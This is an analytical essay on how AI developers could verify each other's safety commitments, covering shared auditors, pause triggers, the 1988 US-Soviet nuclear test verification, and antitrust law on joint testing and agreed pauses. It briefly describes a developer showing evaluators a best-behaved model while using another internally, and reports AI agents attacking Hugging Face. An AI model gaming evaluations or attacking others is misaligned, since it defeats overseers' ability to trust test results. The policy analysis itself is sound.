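If several developers hire the same auditor, each can learn whether the others are keeping their promises without inspecting them directly. Alaga and Schuett included such an auditor in one of their four versions of coordinated pausing, the agreed pause from the first section. In that version, the auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the other three, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, developers agree among themselves to pause, or the law requires both the tests and the pause.

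A single auditor gives every developer the same test, so none can suspect that a competitor set itself an easier one. Having the auditor report failures also removes a developer's temptation to keep quiet about its own.

For a pause to work, the auditor has to tell its other clients that a model has failed, what kind of danger it poses and which work they must stop. They don't need the developer's name, the score or the method that produced the dangerous ability. Once the developer has a repair, it could let the auditor share that too. Training methods, model weights and launch dates should stay with the auditor.

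Even a bare notice reveals a good deal. If there are three clients, each of the two that passed learns that one of its two competitors failed and that a competitor has reached a certain level of ability. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge tends to make teams less careful, though here the agreement to pause should counteract that effect.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a group than for a pair. Suppose the auditor tests four models a year from each of five developers, and a safe model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. With 20 tests a year, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 33%. If the auditor repeated each failed test before telling anyone, and the errors were independent, the chance would fall below 1%. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a badly designed question could cause the same mistake both times. A different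 test would be a better check, and the developer whose model failed should pause while the auditor runs it.

Developers are also wary of the overlap that makes a shared auditor useful. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators were discussing whether to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cool-off periods. Such rules need not prevent an organisation from serving both companies, as METR does. It could put a separate team in each and have the teams send only a pass or a fail to a small central office. Large accounting firms handle competing clients in a similar way. But specialists in AI deception are much scarcer than accountants, and a small nonprofit may not have enough of them for two teams.

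### The nuclear tests of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range. They had signed but not ratified a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the administration was mistaken. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

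The two governments also disagreed about how to measure explosions. The Americans wanted to measure them on site, and the Soviets preferred to use seismic stations. In the Joint Verification Experiment, they tried both methods on one explosion in each country.

American and Soviet experts first visited each other's nuclear test sites in January 1988. The Americans then hosted an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets hosted one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each host let several dozen of the other side's specialists bring instruments and work at the site. The specialists ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they used electrical pulses to measure how quickly the cable shortened, which let them calculate the size of the explosion. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves and exchanged the data, along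 with figures on some earlier tests.

Both sides kept their weapon designs secret. A cable that close to a bomb could pick up signals about how the bomb worked, so the arrangements had to keep the visitors' instruments from recording those signals. A 1990 protocol to the treaty allowed on-site measurement of larger tests and required the visitors to bring two identical sets of equipment, so the host could examine one and let them use the other. The treaty came into force that December.

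Two features of the experiment would suit AI developers. The host and the visitors measured the same explosion, so each could check its figures against the other's. Companies A and B could likewise run one agreed test on the same copy of B's model. If A found 40 failures in 1,000 attempts and B reported 5, they would know that one of them had made a mistake or was hiding something. The equivalent of the second set of equipment would be a second copy of the tester's software, which the host could search for anything that might copy its secrets.

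The comparison is weak in other respects. The treaty limited a nuclear test's yield, which is a single number, whereas there is no agreed measure of how deceptive a model is. Seismometers can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a developer can train a model without its competitors noticing. Both countries already had nuclear weapons and were not competing to sell them, so a visitor who learned too much was less of a commercial threat than an engineer from a rival developer would be.

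The hosts also knew in advance which explosion the visitors would measure. That was acceptable in 1988 because the governments were testing whether the instruments worked, not trying to catch each other cheating. If a joint AI evaluation is announced weeks ahead, a developer could prepare its best-behaved model for the visit and keep using a different one internally.

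## What does competition law allow, and what does it require?

Unlike the American and Soviet governments, which could write their own rules for comparing results in 1988, AI developers that want to test each other's models or slow down together must obey competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, they can probably run joint tests and warn each other about faults under existing law, but an agreement to pause development would be legally dangerous. American law does not require these exchanges to be fair. An EU regulation comes closer to requiring fairness, because it gives joint research an automatic exemption only if every party has access to the results.

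### Two standards under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

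If two developers agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, they would probably lose an antitrust case under the per se rule, even if they spent all the extra money on safety. If they ran a joint test, the plaintiff would have to show that the test harmed competition, and the developers could respond that it improved their products.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is not a complete defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers would face the same problem if they defended a pause by arguing that competition makes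 AI dangerous.

### Where each form of cooperation falls

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge but that legal uncertainty still deters companies from trying it. The main forms of cooperation compare roughly as follows.

| Cooperation | Likely standard | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing, incident reports, building test models together | Rule of reason | Low |
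| Exchange of release dates, product plans or future prices | Usually rule of reason, but the exchange can be evidence of an illegal agreement | Substantial |
| Agreement that one company serves businesses and the other consumers | Per se | Very high |
| Agreed pause | Probably per se | Very high |
| Pause that one company chooses alone | No agreement to judge | Low |

The legal risk of a pause depends on who makes the decision. Felstead examines the four versions of coordinated pausing described in the previous section. A developer that pauses alone has made no agreement, and one that pauses because the law requires it does not break antitrust law. A contract to pause is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output.

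A shared auditor does not remove this problem, since one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor with fixed tests could at least help the developers argue for the rule of reason. The argument draws on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to college sport because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on rules. The comparison seems weak, because developers already sell models without agreeing on when to pause, and even the NCAA lost its case.

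In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent. Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### Information that a willing partner cannot match

Competition law can make an exchange unequal even when both companies want to be open. Suppose developers A and B promise to tell each other how they will repair the faults they find. A plans to block a new kind of attack with a filter, and it can describe the filter with little legal risk. B plans to delay its next model by two months and retrain it. Explaining this would reveal B's release date to a competitor, so B's lawyers may let it say only that a repair is under way. A would then give more information than it gets.

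Felstead notes that a competitor might infer commercially sensitive information from access to an unreleased model, even if nobody mentions prices or dates. Deeper testing of unreleased models, which would do most to prevent harm, therefore carries more legal risk than the 2025 tests of public models.

Companies can reduce the risk by choosing testers who have no part in pricing or product decisions, or by having an outside evaluator report the faults without revealing launch plans. A parity clause that allows substitutes should also allow them for information that B cannot lawfully share. But B should withhold only the sensitive details, not a whole incident report because one paragraph mentions a launch date.

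### What notification gives a joint project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) partly protects joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. Under the Act, courts must judge a covered joint venture by the rule of reason. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing, and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together.

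The partners in a joint venture get further protection if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC. Someone who wins a private antitrust case can normally collect three times the damage suffered, but only the actual damage if the venture notified the agencies and stayed within what it described. A venture that wins may also be able to recover its legal costs.

After signing a written agreement, the partners have 90 days to notify the government, which then publishes their names and a general description of the project. If AI developers filed such notices, outsiders would get some of the information they now lack about safety contracts.

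Notification does not give immunity, and a court can still find the project illegal and stop it. The Act guarantees the rule of reason only to those who make or carry out a contract, so an informal exchange between researchers may not qualify. The Act also excludes unnecessary exchanges about prices, sales or marketing, and agreements that restrict the supply of a product, which would probably include a pause. Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, also describes the protection as partial.

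### The missing American guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the two agencies' 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a project. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier developers, probably because there are so few of them.

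The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they believed the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and the Justice Department said the withdrawal had left companies without guidance in an important area.

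In July, the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In the meantime, they judge collaborations case by case, as the law firm Keller and Heckman explained in *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026).

### Felstead's proposed reforms

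Felstead offers several ways to reduce the uncertainty, each with a drawback.

| Proposal | Effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the NCRPA | Covers pauses that respond to a defined risk, for a limited time and subject to review | Courts would still judge a pause by its effects on competition |
| Exempt safety information | Protects exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models | Companies might describe commercial talks as safety work |
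| Issue new guidelines | Creates a safe harbour for safety research, or promises the rule of reason | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a new administration can change course |
| Use the business review procedure | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | It can decline to answer or change its mind later |

The amendment might achieve less than it appears to, because the NCRPA directs courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", a phrase that does not obviously cover a lower risk of disaster. Given the engineers' case, developers might still lose even if a court judged their pause under the rule of reason.

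An exemption would give companies more certainty. Felstead would model it on a 2015 law that exempted exchanges about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which Felstead supports. Under the draft, the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applied. That power partly addresses the fear that companies would disguise commercial talks as safety cooperation, but only if an agency finds out about the talks.

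It is harder to show that developers need any of these reforms for testing or incident sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement without a special exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran their 2025 tests without one. But the Forum's agreement took about a year to work out with members' experts and lawyers. The legal uncertainty may therefore have delayed cooperation or limited its depth without preventing it.

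### The European condition on access

Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066 automatically exempts certain research agreements from the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. It covers technical testing as well as the development of products, so some joint safety work could qualify. Its main rules are these:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Results | Every party must have full access to the final results, for further research and commercial use |
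| Existing know-how | If the parties will use the results separately, each must have access to any of the others' know-how that is indispensable for doing so |
| Payment | Parties can charge for access, but not so much that the price effectively blocks it |
| Exceptions | Universities, research institutes and commercial research services can agree to use results only for further research. Parties that specialise in different uses can limit commercial access accordingly |
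| Market share | Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign |
| Duration | The exemption lasts as long as the research, plus seven years from the first sale if the parties exploit the results jointly. After that, it continues only while their combined share is no more than 25% |
| Forbidden terms | Price-fixing, most limits on output or sales, and bans on independent research in the same field after the project ends remove the whole exemption |

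The regulation comes much closer than American law to requiring comparable access, at least to results, but it does not require equal contributions. According to its preamble, which Felstead quotes, joint research is likely to be most useful when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A developer with computing power and one with biologists could therefore qualify, as long as both had access to the results.

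The condition can conflict with the limits that competitors want on how findings are used. For example, the term sheet in an earlier section would let testers use what they learned for monitors and repairs but not for other product work. That limit protects the tested company, but it probably denies testers the full access for commercial use that the condition requires.

The market-share limit may exclude the largest developers anyway. OpenAI and Google together would probably exceed 25% of a market for AI assistants, although an authority might define the market differently. An agreement outside the exemption can still be legal if it does not restrict competition, or if it meets the EU's general conditions for an exception, which include benefits to consumers.

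Full access to results would still favour the company better able to use them. The regulation also would not protect most agreed pauses, because it forbids limits on output.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He wanted the government at least to make these conversations possible, though he did not think it had to join them.

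OpenAI's Chris Lehane said three days later that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the companies' talks appeared to concern safety and not a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because exchanging test results probably does not need a waiver, but agreeing on a slower pace might.

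American officials were wary of the request. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he presented this as his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

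Woodward also said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The original 2014 statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats, and it would be a good model for guidance on sharing jailbreaks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors can coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

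Two former officials also doubted that developers needed an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety was already legal. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

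The companies' request seems to have grown, or at least outsiders understood it more broadly. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A much narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect exchanges about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American companies. Asianet Newsable reported in September that senators had added it to the annual defence bill.

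### What the White House accord changes

Under the accord of 29 September, six companies are to meet regularly to discuss standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary and does not change the Sherman Act. Official encouragement would not be a reliable defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have made the scheme legal.

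The six companies can probably discuss how to test a model for dangerous behaviour at these meetings, but the accord would not protect them if they agreed on release dates there. Felstead mentions a more formal route under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The accord does not appear to be such an agreement.

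On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should use AI within existing law. The memo cites the accord and calls for rigorous internal controls, but the department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo does not replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

### The lawsuit over a slower pace

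Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

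The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei's view that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

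Those two remarks are awkward for the defendants, but they do not prove an agreement. Four executives can support the same essay without promising each other anything. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege more than similar conduct. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies exchanged dates or made one pause conditional on another.

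The July statement may be even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to support a global slowdown. Competitors can generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law. The plaintiffs accept this and do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for AI rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

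In November, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case as new. There appears to be no public report of a ruling on whether the companies made an illegal agreement. Even an unsuccessful suit could make developers more cautious, because lawyers may advise executives not to respond publicly to a competitor's safety proposal.

### Does balance among large developers exclude small ones?

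A rule that each member must match what it receives favours companies that have a lot to give. A developer with ten safety researchers cannot match the reports of one with three hundred. If the large companies share only with partners that can match them, they get safer products, while the small developer has to find the same faults alone.

Ferguson objected that new regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere likewise objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Some lawmakers had similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

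These critics have a better case against shared standards than against a pause. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller developers could use the time to catch up, and much of the harm would fall on the leaders' customers. But a standard can exclude a small developer if customers or governments require it and the developer cannot afford the tests.

Open membership reduces the legal risk but does not remove it. The NCRPA extends its protection to standards organisations that use open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal. Under EU guidelines, a standards agreement will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, companies are free not to adopt the standard, and they can get access to it on fair terms. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore have a legal reason to admit smaller developers, including those that release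 open models.

A large company can still dominate an open body. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an American association that wrote a widely used electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. They won the vote narrowly, but the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as lobbying exempt from antitrust law. AI developers could reduce this risk by limiting each company to one vote and reserving seats for smaller developers and independent experts.

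Publishing everything would be safer for competition but not always for the public, because attackers could use a new jailbreak before developers had blocked it. Developers could reasonably publish standards and test methods, but share unrepaired faults only with developers that meet published security requirements. A small developer that met those requirements could join without reporting as much as the largest member. It could report the faults its own staff found and pay a fee based on its revenue.
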